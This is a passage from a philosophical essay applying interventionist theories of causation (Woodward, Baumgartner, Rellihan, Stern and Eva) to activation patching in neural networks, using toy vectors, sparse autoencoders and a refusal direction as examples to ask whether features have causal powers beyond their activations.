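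An *off-target change* is a change to some other feature, and researchers can often control for it. Suppose the network also represents a feature with the direction u = (1, 0), whose value is the first entry of the vector. This value is 1 on the original input, 2 after the direction patch, and 5 after the full patch. If the output changes, the second feature may be the cause instead of z. This is an ordinary confounder, and Scheines's remedy of comparing cases with the same value of the other variable works here. The researcher can move h along (0, 1) instead of along w. Adding (0, 1) twice gives (1, 3), which raises z to 4 and keeps the second feature at 1.

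The size of an off-target change depends on how much the two directions overlap. A direction patch changes the second feature by (u·w)/(w·w) times the change in z. In the example, z changes by 2 and the second feature changes by half of that, or 1. The change is zero only when u and w are perpendicular.

But (1, 3) is not simply a cleaner intervention than (2, 2), because keeping u fixed changes another feature that (2, 2) preserves. The feature with direction (1, −1), whose value is the first entry minus the second, is 0 at both (1, 1) and (2, 2) but −2 at (1, 3). An instruction to set z to 4 and leave everything else alone therefore doesn't determine a vector unless it specifies which other features to hold fixed.

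Grant and colleagues give a more general formula that makes the choice explicit. The researcher translates h into new coordinates, one of which is z, replaces that coordinate with the source's value, and translates back. If the other coordinate is the value of u, then (1, 1) becomes (2, 1) in the new coordinates, the patch changes this to (4, 1), and translating back gives (1, 3). If the other coordinate is the first entry minus the second, the same procedure gives (2, 2). Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues describe as a way to learn such coordinates by training, uses a rotation. The rotated axes are perpendicular, so patching one of them gives the same result as a direction patch.

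### When there are too many features to hold fixed

To change z while holding several other features fixed, a researcher needs a direction v that is perpendicular to the directions of those features, so that their values do not change. The dot product w·v must also be nonzero, so that z changes.

Such a v exists exactly when w is not a weighted sum of the other directions. If w is such a sum, then w·v is the same weighted sum of the other directions' dot products with v, which are all zero, so z cannot change. Otherwise, the researcher can subtract from w its projection onto the span of the other directions and move along what remains. In the example, subtracting the part of (1, 1) that lies along u = (1, 0) leaves (0, 1), the direction that led to (1, 3).

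If we add a feature with the direction (0, 1), its value is the second entry of the vector, and the value of u is the first. Holding both constant fixes the whole vector, so z stays at 2. In any number of dimensions, if the directions of the other features span the space, only v = 0 is perpendicular to all of them. Holding their values constant then fixes h, so the target feature cannot change.

Language models may well be in this position. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. It mentions a dictionary of 49,152 directions for GPT-2, whose smallest version has 768 numbers per activation vector. A dictionary that reconstructs activation vectors well has to cover most of the directions in which they vary. Its size alone does not guarantee that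 it spans the space, since thousands of directions can lie in a single plane.

Problems arise even when the other features don't span the space. Suppose the only other feature has the direction (1, 0.9), which is close to w. Its value at h is 1.9. To raise z to 4 while keeping this value at 1.9, the researcher has to move h from (1, 1) to (−17, 21). The off-target change is zero, but the new vector is very far from the old one.

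The alternative is to tolerate small off-target changes. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on these changes. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared overlaps between different directions, counting each pair in both orders, add up to at least d(d − m)/m. With 49,152 feature directions in 768 dimensions, this means that when a researcher moves h by one unit along one feature's direction, the squares of the changes to all the other features add up to at least 63 on average. If the changes were spread evenly, each of the other 49,151 features would change by about 0.04.

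### Why autoencoder latents are different

The spanning argument treats a feature value as a weighted sum that can take any value, positive or negative, so holding it fixed imposes an equation on h. Holding an autoencoder latent at zero imposes only an inequality, because the latent stays at zero as long as its weighted sum stays below the threshold. *Top-k* autoencoders, such as the one *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses to steer vision models, keep the k largest activations and set the rest to zero, so an inactive latent stays at zero as long as it does not enter the top k.

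An arrangement of three features in two dimensions from Shi and colleagues shows the difference. The feature directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, so they add up to zero. If each feature value is a plain weighted sum, the three values also add up to zero, and any two determine the third. A simple kind of latent replaces negative values with zero. When h has length 2 and points along the first direction, the weighted sums are 2, −1 and −1, and the latents are 2, 0 and 0. Doubling h changes the weighted sums to 4, −2 and −2, and the latents to 4, 0 and 0. Only the first latent changes, even though there are more features than dimensions.

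This makes independent control of latents easier than the spanning argument implies. If 50 latents are active in a model with 768 numbers per vector, holding them fixed imposes at most 50 equations on those 768 numbers. The thousands of inactive latents only limit how far h can move, because moving too far would turn one of them on.

But the thresholds belong to the autoencoder, which is not part of the network under study. When the other two weighted sums in the three-feature example fell from −1 to −2, their latents stayed the same, but the later layers still received a different vector. The autoencoder's thresholds don't determine whether those layers respond to the difference.

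Holding every latent fixed does not necessarily fix h. Geiger and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders never reconstruct activations perfectly in practice, so two vectors may have the same latents but different reconstruction errors. But each latent is calculated from h, so it cannot change unless h does. Thresholds make some off-target changes avoidable, but changing a latent still requires changing its realizer, h.

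### Holding the feature value fixed

A researcher can't change z while holding h fixed, but can change h while holding z fixed by adding any vector v for which w·v = 0. For example, the vectors (2, 2), (1, 3) and (5, −1) all have z = 4, and they differ from one another only by multiples of (1, −1).

A researcher can also do the reverse of a direction patch by keeping the part of h along w and taking the remainder from a real source run. With the source's remainder (3, −3), the result is (4, −2), which keeps z at 2 and takes everything else from the source. Causal scrubbing, as Geiger and colleagues describe it, applies a similar idea to a whole network. The researcher hypothesizes which variables the network computes, then replaces activations with those from another input for which the relevant variable has the same value. This is a looser form of control because it holds constant the value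 that the hypothesis assigns to the input, not the measured value of w·h.

Some changes of this sort cannot affect the output. If the next layer begins by multiplying h by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then adding v to h leaves the product the same. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to the "behavioral null-space", which contains every change that leaves the output the same for all the activation vectors in a chosen set. If we take the output to be the choice between refusing and answering, the feature-level claim about refusal implies that every v with w·v = 0 lies in the behavioral null-space.

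In a neural network, the formula for the feature value is w·h, and researchers can set activations, as Geiger and colleagues put it, "with perfect precision and accuracy". They can therefore test directly whether the activation vector makes a difference when the feature value is held fixed. A neuroscientist could not run this test for Shamus's belief, because nobody has a formula for the brain states that realize it.

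## Woodward's reply: realizers need not be held fixed

Baumgartner's argument assumes that testing a variable's effects requires holding its realizer fixed. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011; final version 2015), Woodward replied that arguments of this kind are mistaken about what an experimenter should hold fixed. The paper loosens the definitions so that an intervention on a variable may also change whatever that variable supervenes on. According to Baumgartner, Woodward maintains that the 2003 definitions already meant this.

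### Independent fixability

One way to stop the argument is to restrict which variables may appear together in a causal model. Woodward's condition is *independent fixability* (IF), which a set of variables meets if interventions could set each variable to any of its values while other interventions set the rest to any of theirs. A combination of values counts as possible unless logic, mathematics, meaning or metaphysical necessity rules it out, even if it never occurs in nature.

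In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward borrows an example from the philosopher David Lewis. Saying "hello" and saying "hello" loudly are not distinct enough for one to cause the other, because nobody can do the second without doing the first. A particle's position and momentum are distinct enough, even though momentum is mass times the rate at which position changes.

In the toy network with w = (1, 1), no intervention can set h to (1, 1) and z to 4, because (1, 1) gives z = 2. A set that contains both z and h therefore violates IF. Baumgartner applies (M) to such a set, so making IF a precondition for using (M) would block his argument.

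It would block the researcher's conclusion too, because the definitions would then imply nothing about whether z causes the logits relative to that set. Removing h from the set restores IF, but a patch still fails (IV), because (IV) isn't relative to a variable set. Woodward therefore had to change (IV).

### The amended definitions

In *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, Baumgartner labels the new definitions (IV\*) and (M\*). An intervention variable I for X with respect to Y must still cause X and act as a switch. The other two conditions become:

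- (IV.iii\*) Every causal path from I to Y goes through X, or through a variable related to X by supervenience or definition.
- (IV.iv\*) I is statistically independent of every cause of Y that lies neither on a path through X nor on a path through a variable related to X by supervenience or definition.

(M\*) makes a matching exception. X is a direct cause of Y relative to a variable set if and only if some possible (IV\*) intervention on X would change Y, or its probability distribution, while every other variable in the set stays fixed, except those related to X or Y by supervenience or definition. For contributing causes, variables on a path from a realizer to Y may also change.

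Woodward describes the change to (M) without writing out a new definition, so (M\*) is Baumgartner's reconstruction. The experimenter must still hold ordinary confounders fixed, meaning any other variables in the set that have a causal or correlational link to X and Y.

Because (M\*) includes these exceptions, it applies even to sets that violate IF. IF is still useful for testing whether a proposed cause and effect are distinct enough to be causally related.

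### A direction patch under the new definitions

In the toy network, a direction patch moves h from (1, 1) to (2, 2), which raises z from 2 to 4. The patch acts as a switch because it sets z to 4 whatever the earlier layers computed. It reaches the logits through h, which disqualified it under (IV). But (IV\*) exempts that path because z supervenes on h, and the patch has no other path to the logits because it writes only to h. The researcher uses the same prompt with and without the patch, so the patch is not correlated with the prompt or with the vectors at other token positions. The patch therefore satisfies (IV\*), and if the logits change, z is a cause of them.

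A full patch also raises z to 4, but it does so by moving h to (5, −1), which changes the feature with direction (1, −1) from 0 to 6. If that second feature affects the logits, the full patch also has a path to the logits through that feature. This path is not exempt, because some vector exists for every combination of the two features' values, so neither feature supervenes on the other. The full patch then fails the test, while the direction patch passes because it leaves the second feature at 0. (IV\*) thus allows the unavoidable change of realizer but not off-target changes.

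This depends on reading the exemption strictly. One could also argue that all of a patch's paths are exempt, because a patch acts only by writing to h. Copying a whole vector would then count as a proper intervention on every feature at once. Suppose the output depends on z alone. The full patch changes both the output and the second feature, so the loose reading would make the second feature a cause of the output, even though moving h along (1, −1) never changes the output. Woodward needs the strict reading to avoid this conclusion.

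The words "or definition" are a problem even then. In this network z is the sum of the two entries of h, so the first entry is related to z by definition and (IV\*) exempts it. But if the network uses the first entry to represent something else, a careful experimenter would want to control for it. Woodward's wording also doesn't specify which definitions count. The value z also equals the second feature plus twice the second entry, and that definition would exempt the second feature after all.

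Woodward doubts that the conditions are sufficient. A footnote in *Downward Causation and Levels* discusses variables so scattered across a system that nobody could measure or manipulate them by higher-level means. Woodward would like to require some coherence, as when a heat bath has a coordinated effect on the molecules of a gas, but admits to not knowing how to state this precisely. A feature value is a weighted sum of thousands of entries, so it is scattered. A refusal direction might still qualify, because users can raise z by making harmful requests. But there may be no kind of request that moves h specifically along a direction picked at random.

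### Why a realizer might not be a confounder

Experimenters hold variables fixed to rule out other explanations of the outcome. Woodward argues that a realizer isn't another explanation, and appeals first to variables related by definition. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds of cholesterol, and nobody would test its effect on heart disease while holding both kinds fixed. Brad Weslake makes the same point with Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon that pecks at anything red and is shown something scarlet. Nobody can change whether the object is red while keeping it scarlet, but it would be silly to conclude that redness has no effect on the pecking.

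Woodward's other main example is a drug trial. A researcher can describe the drug coarsely, by its large-scale properties, or finely, by its chemistry. Giving patients the drug changes both variables, and the researcher can't change the coarse variable while holding the chemistry fixed. No reasonable researcher would infer from this that the drug, coarsely described, has no effect.

In *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice*, Baetu quotes and rejects a further argument that what would happen in an impossible case cannot show us what a belief causes. This argument resembles Shapiro and Sober's.

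Woodward (2022) makes this a general rule in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*. An intervention on a higher-level variable also changes its realizer, in a way consistent with the variable's new value, and the realizer is not a potential confounder. If interventions had to leave realizers unchanged, every higher-level variable would be causally inert.

A classic physiology experiment follows Woodward's rule. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used a voltage clamp to hold the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane at chosen levels, and observed how the currents through the membrane responded. The voltage depends on how charges are arranged along the membrane, but Hodgkin and Huxley did not hold that arrangement fixed while changing the voltage. Woodward counts the voltage as a cause of the behavior of the membrane's ion channels. Experimenters could also alter the channels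 while the clamp held the voltage steady, so cause and effect meet IF.

### Baumgartner's answer

Baumgartner accepts Woodward's verdict on the examples but denies that they support the general rule, because in each one the higher-level variable reduces to the lower-level ones. Total cholesterol, for example, is just the sum of its two kinds. A claim about the total and a claim about the two kinds describe the same physiological mechanism in more or less detail, so neither can confound a test of the other.

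For red and scarlet, Baumgartner relies on Eric Funkhouser's analysis of general properties and their specific versions. Colors occupy a space whose three dimensions are hue, brightness and saturation. Red is a region of that space, and the exact red of a Coca-Cola can is a point in it. Redness is then nothing more than the set of specific reds and has its effects in virtue of them. Funkhouser thinks mental properties and brain states don't fit this pattern, because they may vary along different dimensions.

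The medical researcher also assumes reduction, in that if the drug works, it works because of its chemistry, and only one causal process leads from swallowing the pill to recovery. If there were two irreducible routes, one from the chemistry and one from the large-scale properties, changing the chemistry and the large-scale properties together would leave it unclear which had cured the patient.

Non-reductive physicalists believe that minds and brains are related in this irreducible way. When two irreducible properties are *not* linked by supervenience, everyone agrees that an experimenter should hold one fixed while testing the other. Treating mental properties differently requires a principle that Baumgartner labels (†). According to this principle, if two causally unrelated variables cannot vary independently because one non-reductively supervenes on the other, their correlation cannot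 confound the data. Baumgartner claims only that reducible examples give no reason to believe (†), not that it is false.

### Where a feature value belongs

A feature value fits the reducible cases almost perfectly, because z equals w·h by definition, just as total cholesterol is by definition a sum. The color analysis also carries over. Activation space corresponds to color space, each activation vector is a point in it, and the vectors with z = 4 form a region.

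Confounding is then no longer a worry, because a direction patch makes only one change. The feature value z describes that change coarsely and the vector h describes it in full, so the two are not rival causes of the effect.

But if z is only a summary of h, the autonomy claim fails too. Any effect z has on the logits is in virtue of h, so z has no influence that is irreducible to h. A researcher can't use reducibility to rule out confounding in a patching experiment and then report that the feature has causal powers of its own. To claim such powers, the researcher has to treat the feature as irreducible, and then Woodward's examples no longer show that the change in h was harmless.

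This dilemma does not make reduction too easy, because whether a property reduces depends on whether a function of its base specifies what the property is. Supervenience guarantees only a function in the mathematical sense, since each base state goes with exactly one higher-level state. If that were enough for reduction, every supervening property would reduce and non-reductive physicalism would be false from the start. The function for z does specify what z is. Non-reductive physicalists deny that any formula over brain states does this for a belief, even if some enormous table correctly pairs brain states with beliefs.

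A different reply uses a weaker notion of autonomy. Rellihan (2024), in *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation*, distinguishes two conditions in Woodward's recent work. A higher-level variable is causally relevant if some interventions on it change the effect. It is autonomous if its realizers also make no further difference to the effect once its value is given. For example, a gas's temperature meets both conditions with respect to a thermometer reading, even though temperature is average molecular energy. A feature value could be autonomous in this sense and still reduce to h.

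But that restates the feature-level claim, and it doesn't give the feature any influence beyond that of the activations. Woodward asks for no more than this. *Downward Causation and Levels* argues that higher-level variables are permissible, meaning that one can use them without losing explanatory information. It doesn't argue that they explain better than lower-level ones. Baumgartner also notes that Woodward has never explicitly endorsed non-reductive physicalism. The dilemma is therefore a problem for those who want the autonomy claim, but not for Woodward.

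Even if z is a separate cause, (M\*) would confine its separate influence to a single step of the computation. Baumgartner shows that, under the new definitions, a mental property has an influence separate from that of its base only on the first physical effect outside the base. After that, the two influences coincide. Suppose z is a feature value in layer 10. If a researcher holds all the vectors in layer 11 fixed, changing z no longer affects the output.

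### If the feature is the concept

Researchers often use "feature" to mean the concept that a direction represents, rather than the number z. That usage might seem to restore the autonomy claim, because the concept of the Louvre is not defined as a weighted sum.

If the feature is a property of the prompt, such as being about the Louvre, there is no supervenience problem, because the prompt comes before the activations and causes them. A researcher can change it by typing something else. But when activations from the Louvre run are patched into the Colosseum run, the prompt is still about the Colosseum, so the patch tests what happens inside the network, not the effect of the prompt's topic.

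The more natural candidate is the network's *representing* the Louvre. A vector probably could not do this by itself, since the same list of numbers could occur in another network whose later layers use it to track verb tense. What a vector represents seems to depend also on what usually produces it and how later layers use it. Different networks can presumably also represent the Louvre with different directions, so this property is more like a belief than like total cholesterol.

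Representing would then fall on the other side of the dilemma. Its definition would no longer exclude autonomy, but the examples of cholesterol, color and drugs would no longer show that changing the realizer is harmless. Within one trained network the weights stay the same, so what the network represents at a given position can change only if h does. Every patch still changes both h and what is represented, and the researcher needs (†) or a replacement.

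Some philosophers hold that what a state represents depends partly on its history. On that view, a researcher could change what a vector represents while keeping the vector fixed. Suppose two networks have identical weights, but one was trained on text about landmarks and the other was assembled by chance. Given the same prompt, they compute the same activations and logits, even if only the trained network represents the Louvre. So the part of representation that depends on history can be manipulated independently of the vector, but it has no causal effect on the output.

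### Features picked out by their effects

Some features are named for their effects. Suppose a researcher computes a candidate direction at every layer, steers the model with each, keeps the one that most reliably produces refusals, and calls it the refusal direction. "The refusal direction causes refusal" may then seem true by definition.

Rellihan finds a similar difficulty in functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever state plays a certain causal role. In the standard example, pain is the state that results from tissue damage and causes avoidance behavior. In humans, the firing of C-fibers, a type of nerve fiber, is supposed to play this role. If causing avoidance is part of what pain is, no intervention could produce pain without avoidance. Pain and avoidance then violate IF, so pain cannot cause avoidance, which contradicts the definition of pain. Rellihan concludes that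 functionalism is inconsistent with Woodward's condition. C-fiber firing does not have this problem, because a surgeon could cut the pathways from the C-fibers to the neurons that start the behavior.

Rellihan argues that bringing in probabilities doesn't help. If pain by definition causes avoidance with probability p, then someone can be in pain without avoiding anything. But the effect variable is now the probability of avoidance, and nobody can be in pain while that probability differs from p.

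The number z is like C-fiber firing. The researcher found w by looking at effects, but once w is fixed, refusal doesn't appear in the formula z = w·h. One can raise z and then overwrite a later layer so that the model answers anyway. So z and refusal satisfy IF, and the claim that z causes refusal could turn out to be false on the next prompt. The search guarantees only that the chosen direction worked well on the prompts used to choose it. The best of many candidates tends to look better than it is, but that is a statistical problem, and testing on fresh prompts corrects for it.

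If "the refusal feature" instead means whichever direction makes the model refuse, then it is trivial that the refusal feature makes the model refuse, provided that such a direction exists. The experiment still shows that one exists and that it is w.

A stricter definition would count the feature as active in a run only if it produces a refusal in that run. An active feature without a refusal would then be impossible, and the feature would no longer be a candidate cause of refusal. In a similar case that Woodward discusses, philosophers once argued that the desire to drink beer cannot cause drinking because the logical connection between them is too close. Woodward replies that people can have the desire without drinking and can drink without the desire, so the two meet IF. If someone insisted that drinking logically implies the desire, the relation would fail IF and count as non-causal,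 and Woodward accepts that result.

Functional definitions further complicate patching. C-fibers firing in a dish are not pain, because nothing there connects them with damage or avoidance. Rellihan therefore distinguishes the *core realizer*, the state that plays the role, from the *total realizer*, which also includes the surroundings that let it play that role. A high value of z is at most the core realizer of a refusal feature. The total realizer also includes the later weights that turn a high z into a refusal, and perhaps the link from harmful requests to z. But a patch must cut z off from its usual causes to meet the switch condition. If a state counts as the feature only when a harmful request caused it, a patch on a harmless prompt produces a high z without the feature. A functionalist can avoid this by requiring only that harmful requests *typically* produce the state.

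Near the output, a relation that looks causal can be an arithmetic identity. Leaving aside a rescaling step, a typical transformer computes each token's logit as the dot product of the final activation vector with that token's weights. Let w be the weights for "Sorry" minus the weights for "Sure". In the final layer, z is then the difference between the two logits. No intervention could change z without changing that difference, or the difference without changing z, so z doesn't cause the difference.

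In an earlier layer, the same direction can be a genuine cause, because later layers can add to z or cancel it. But the running sum carries z forward, so adding 1 to z adds 1 to the logit difference unless the later layers respond to the change. The same would happen in a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about refusal. Such a steering result supports the edit claim but is poor evidence that the model represents refusal.

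### Whether the amendment lowers experimental standards

Baetu objects that Woodward's solution amounts to accepting confounded experiments. A controlled experiment supports a causal claim by eliminating the alternatives. If a psychological variable supervenes on a biological one, the test and control conditions differ in the psychological variable, its biological base and the outcome. Either of the first two differences could explain the third, and exempting one of them from control by definition doesn't rule it out. Baetu also distrusts the analogy with definitions. A claim that one physical quantity depends on another needs testing, unlike a definition, which reveals nothing about how the world is built. Experiments in neuroscience test for causation but not for supervenience.

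Baetu would replace fixability with *comparability*, which requires that two systems start out alike and develop alike except for the intervention and its consequences. The experimenter then needn't know the background causes or keep them constant. But it remains uncertain whether the intervention affects only its target. Baetu discusses a 1997 experiment by Pierre Rainville and colleagues in which hypnotic suggestion changed how unpleasant a painful stimulus felt, but not how intense it felt, and also changed activity in the brain's anterior cingulate cortex. The suggestion may have acted on the unpleasantness itself, or on brain activity that then produced the patients' reports. Baetu thinks only more information about what the variables refer to can settle this.

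Patching satisfies comparability about as well as any experiment could. Baetu grants that a good comparison can show that the intervention itself made a difference even when its target is uncertain, and for a network this is the edit claim.

The objection is weaker against claims about z. Baetu wants independent evidence of supervenience, and here a line of arithmetic provides it. Baetu also allows that, if reductionists are right, a psychological and a biological variable may refer to the same activity and so not be distinct. A feature value and its vector are close to this case. The relevant rival explanations are other features that the patch changed, and (IV\*), read strictly, still requires the researcher to rule those out.

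Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, reject the amendment for a different reason. They think relaxing the conditions merely to allow supervening causes misses the point. In their view, a real higher-level cause must come before its effect, act on it through some mechanism, and be open to an intervention that doesn't directly change the lower level. They therefore propose a system in which several functions supervene on the base, while a sequence of indices determines how the functions combine. The sequence doesn't supervene on the base, so it can follow its own laws and then change the base through feedback control. A feature value is a single function of h, so it lacks this independence.

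However, Ohmura and colleagues want to explain how a higher level can change its own base. Activation patching doesn't require z to change h, and Woodward would agree that it can't, because z and h violate IF. The effect being studied is the output, which comes after both. A patch on z changes the output only through the later layers, which meets the demands for time order and a mechanism. They would still object that nobody can intervene on z without changing h, but for a reducible variable this is no more troubling than being unable to change a total without changing any of the numbers in it.

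Fazzini takes fat-handedness as a sign of where interventionism stops applying, not as a defect in it. Fazzini compares mental causation to a fluid heated from below, which forms rolling currents that then constrain the motion of its particles. The two cases have a similar structure, but Fazzini thinks measurements support a causal role for the currents, whereas there is no evidence of how mental properties interact with their bases. A neural network is more like the fluid in this respect, because the relation between z and h is known exactly and researchers can inspect every later step of the computation.

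Under the strict standard, patching could not show that h affects the output either, because every patch on h also changes the chip states that realize h. Even the edit claim would then fail. If a critic exempts h because its numbers are nothing over and above the states of the chip, the same exemption should cover z, which is nothing over and above a weighted sum of those numbers.

In *Downward Causation Defended*, Woodward (2021) lets realizers vary but requires a higher-level cause to have the same effect whichever lower-level states realize it. By that standard, z counts as a cause of refusal only if the feature-level claim is true.

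## Whether any patching result can favour the feature over the activations

Suppose the feature-level claim is true for refusal, so that two activation vectors with the same feature value z always give the same result. A researcher could still ask whether the feature has an influence of its own, as the autonomy claim says, or whether all the influence belongs to the activations and z only summarizes them. In *The Inherent Empirical Underdetermination of Mental Causation*, Baumgartner (2018) argues that no experiment could answer the corresponding question about minds. Baumgartner, who had already made this argument in 2013, grants Woodward's amended definitions, which allow an intervention on a variable to change its realizer too.

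### Two graphs with the same results

The argument compares two causal graphs, diagrams in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly causes the second. Both graphs contain a patch, the activation vector h, its feature value z, the next layer's result n, and the logits. In both, arrows run from the patch to h and z, from h to n, and from n to the logits. The *feature graph* also has an arrow from z to n. The *activation graph* lacks this arrow, so z has no effects in that graph.

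Baumgartner infers from the amended definitions that whatever changes a supervening variable also changes its base. Since the base does not cause the supervening variable, a single causal path cannot account for both changes, so the patch has two arrows.

In the toy network with w = (1, 1), let n be a single number. On the activation graph, n might equal 2h₁ + 2h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the two entries of h. On the feature graph, the same network might have n = h₁ + h₂ + z, so that half of the effect comes from the activations and half from the feature.

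| Setting | z | n on the activation graph | n on the feature graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch, h = (1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Direction patch, h = (2, 2) | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Full patch, h = (5, −1) | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Zero ablation, h = (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h = (1, 1) with z = 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The graphs differ only in the last row, and no patch can produce that row, because (1, 1) has the feature value 2. This does not depend on the numbers chosen. Baumgartner concludes that for every causal structure in which a supervening variable affects the lower level, there is another in which it does not, and that the two imply the same results for every possible intervention.

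The disputed influence also extends only to the first effect outside the higher-level variable's base, under the amended definitions. Which effect comes first depends on how finely the researcher divides the process. In Baumgartner's example, a decision has its base in the frontal lobe, a signal travels from there to the motor cortex, and the motor cortex moves the body. The decision's arrow goes to the motor cortex if the graph leaves out the signal, and to the signal if the graph includes it.

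The same thing happens in a transformer. A layer typically begins by rescaling the incoming vector, and a researcher who adds the rescaled vector to the graph has to redirect the arrow from z so that it points to this new variable. Each further step the researcher adds shortens the feature's separate influence again. The extra arrow therefore looks more like a result of which steps the researcher includes than a power of the feature, though this doesn't refute the feature graph.

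### What the equations leave for the feature to explain

Interpretability researchers have the model's program, whereas neuroscientists have to infer how one brain state leads to the next. In the model, the next layer's vector is a known function of h and the vectors at other token positions, and the same is true of every later layer up to the logits. A researcher can predict the result of a patch by applying these functions to the new vector, and none of them takes z as an additional input.

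In terms of probability, for any output y,

Pr(y | h, z) = Pr(y | h)

because anyone who knows h can calculate z. Knowing z in addition to h therefore adds no information about the output. The reverse is not guaranteed. Someone who knows only z can usually predict the output better after learning h, unless the feature-level claim is true for that output.

A researcher can rewrite the equations to include z, even though they seem to favour the activation graph. Since z determines the part of h along w, the next layer's result is a function of z and the remainder, r. Every value of z can occur with every value of r, so z and r satisfy independent fixability, and experiments can separate their effects.

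A direction patch changes z and keeps the remainder r the same. If n = 2h₁ + 2h₂, the direction patch raises n from 4 to 8, and so does the full patch, which also changes r. If n were instead h₁ − h₂, the direction patch would leave n at 0 and the full patch would raise it to 6, so the researcher would conclude that n depends on r but not on z.

A patching result can favour the feature z over the remainder r, but not over the whole activation vector h, because h consists of z and r together. An arrow from z in the rewritten graph means that the next layer responds to the part of h along w, and someone who thinks only activations cause anything can accept that. The result also depends on the choice of remainder, since holding different features fixed gives different patches.

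### Backup components

Many causes in a network are hard to detect for a more ordinary reason, which is that another cause would have produced the same effect without them. Mueller (2024) illustrates this in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* with Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same time. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause.

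Networks often have redundant parts, which is one reason engineers can prune them without losing much performance. Suppose two attention heads, A and B, are both active, and the model gives the right answer if at least one of them is. Ablating either head alone doesn't change the answer, but ablating both makes the model fail. The second result rules out a graph in which neither head matters. A graph in which only A matters is also wrong, because it implies that ablating A alone would make the model fail.

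Researchers have also found backup heads, which start to contribute when another head stops working. Ablating only the backup head has no visible effect, but researchers can find it by ablating the main head first. Two heads that are simultaneously sufficient are harder to find, because ablating either one alone doesn't show researchers where to look. Testing every combination is not feasible, since even 100 components form about 10³⁰ sets. Mueller suggests searching greedily, and activating inactive components as well as ablating active ones. As of 2024, researchers had not documented this kind of simultaneous redundancy in large language models. The effects of several components usually add up, so each makes some measurable difference.

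More computing power and better searches help with all of these problems because the heads are separate parts of the network that an experimenter can turn on or off independently. But no search will find a run in which h is (1, 1) and z is 4. Baumgartner makes the same distinction, accepting that ideal experiments can conclusively identify causal structures without non-reductive supervenience.

### One structure drawn twice

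According to Woodward's interventionism, two graphs represent different causal structures only if they imply different results for some possible intervention. The feature graph and the activation graph imply the same results for every possible intervention, so they represent the same causal structure. Woodward therefore considers it a mistake to ask which graph is true, and we can only ask which one represents that structure better.

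Baumgartner replies that, on this view, the amended definitions support higher-level causes only by convention. They require an arrow from z whenever a patch on z changes an effect of h. One could just as well draw as few arrows as the results allow, which would always give the activation graph. The definitions could instead express a factual claim that supervening variables have effects whenever their bases do. But Baumgartner knows of no argument for that claim, and anyone who believes that mental properties have no physical effects would reject the definitions.

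Woodward's answer has a serious drawback in the philosophy of mind, because it turns a long dispute about whether minds move bodies into a dispute about how to draw diagrams. For a feature value, this drawback seems acceptable, because z and h are no more competing causes than total cholesterol and its two kinds are. On this view, the edit claim and the feature-level claim keep their meaning, since both concern what would happen under possible changes to h. The autonomy claim loses its meaning, because it requires the feature graph to be true and the activation graph to be false.

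A related disagreement concerns the two arrows from the patch. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, report that Woodward objects to calling an intervention a common cause of a variable and its realizer, because the effects of a common cause must be independently fixable. They answer that the label is unimportant, but that it matters that the two variables are not identical, because this makes the paths to them different. In a network, however, the patch only overwrites h, and no second operation corresponds to the arrow from the patch to z. This favours Woodward's view that there is only one structure here.

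### The dispute over causal Bayes nets

In 2017 the philosopher Alexander Gebharter argued that, under the standard mathematics of causal inference, the evidence favours the graph in which the higher-level variable has no effects. Stern and Eva reconstruct this argument and reply to it in *Antireductionist Interventionism* (2020).

A causal Bayes net combines a causal graph with a probability distribution over its variables. The *causal Markov condition* requires each variable to be statistically independent of everything except its own effects, given the values of its direct causes. The *causal minimality condition* forbids any arrow that could be removed without violating the Markov condition. Gebharter includes supervenience by letting an arrow mean either that one variable causes another or that the second supervenes on the first.

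The graph for a network then has an arrow from h to z, for supervenience, and one from h to n, for causation. For any given value of h, z can take only one value, so it cannot be correlated with n. The graph therefore satisfies the Markov condition without an arrow from z to n, and adding one would violate minimality. Stern and Eva point out that the argument only requires the lower-level state to influence the effect, not to be sufficient for it.

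The argument assumes an arrow from h to n, which matters if the feature-level claim is true. Suppose n = 2z. Given z, the vector h provides no further information about n, so a graph with arrows from h to z and from z to n, but none directly from h to n, also satisfies both conditions. Minimality rules out arrows to n from both z and h, but it doesn't determine which one to remove. Choosing to keep the arrow from h depends on the prior assumption that causation happens at the lower level. If n also depends on the remainder, the arrow from h must stay and the one from z must be removed.

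Stern and Eva dispute a different step. They argue that a missing arrow in one graph does not show that there is no causation. Suppose that birth control pills directly raise the risk of thrombosis but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is a risk factor, and that the two effects cancel exactly. A graph containing only the pill and thrombosis would have no arrow, because the two are uncorrelated. Adding pregnancy to the graph reveals both effects. Stern and Eva conclude that a cause need only show up in one suitable set of variables, not in all.

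For a feature value, the obvious candidate is a set that leaves out h. If the set contains only z and n, the Markov condition requires an arrow between them because they are correlated. But a graph that omits a common cause can wrongly connect its effects, as in the case of the lighthouse keeper, so the usual rule is that a set must include all common causes of its variables. This rule allows h to be omitted, since h causes n but not z. A defender of Gebharter's argument can demand a stricter rule, under which the set must also include any shared supervenience base. Then h must be included, and z loses its arrow. Stern and Eva show that the mathematics alone does not force anyone to adopt the stricter rule, but they don't claim to have refuted it.

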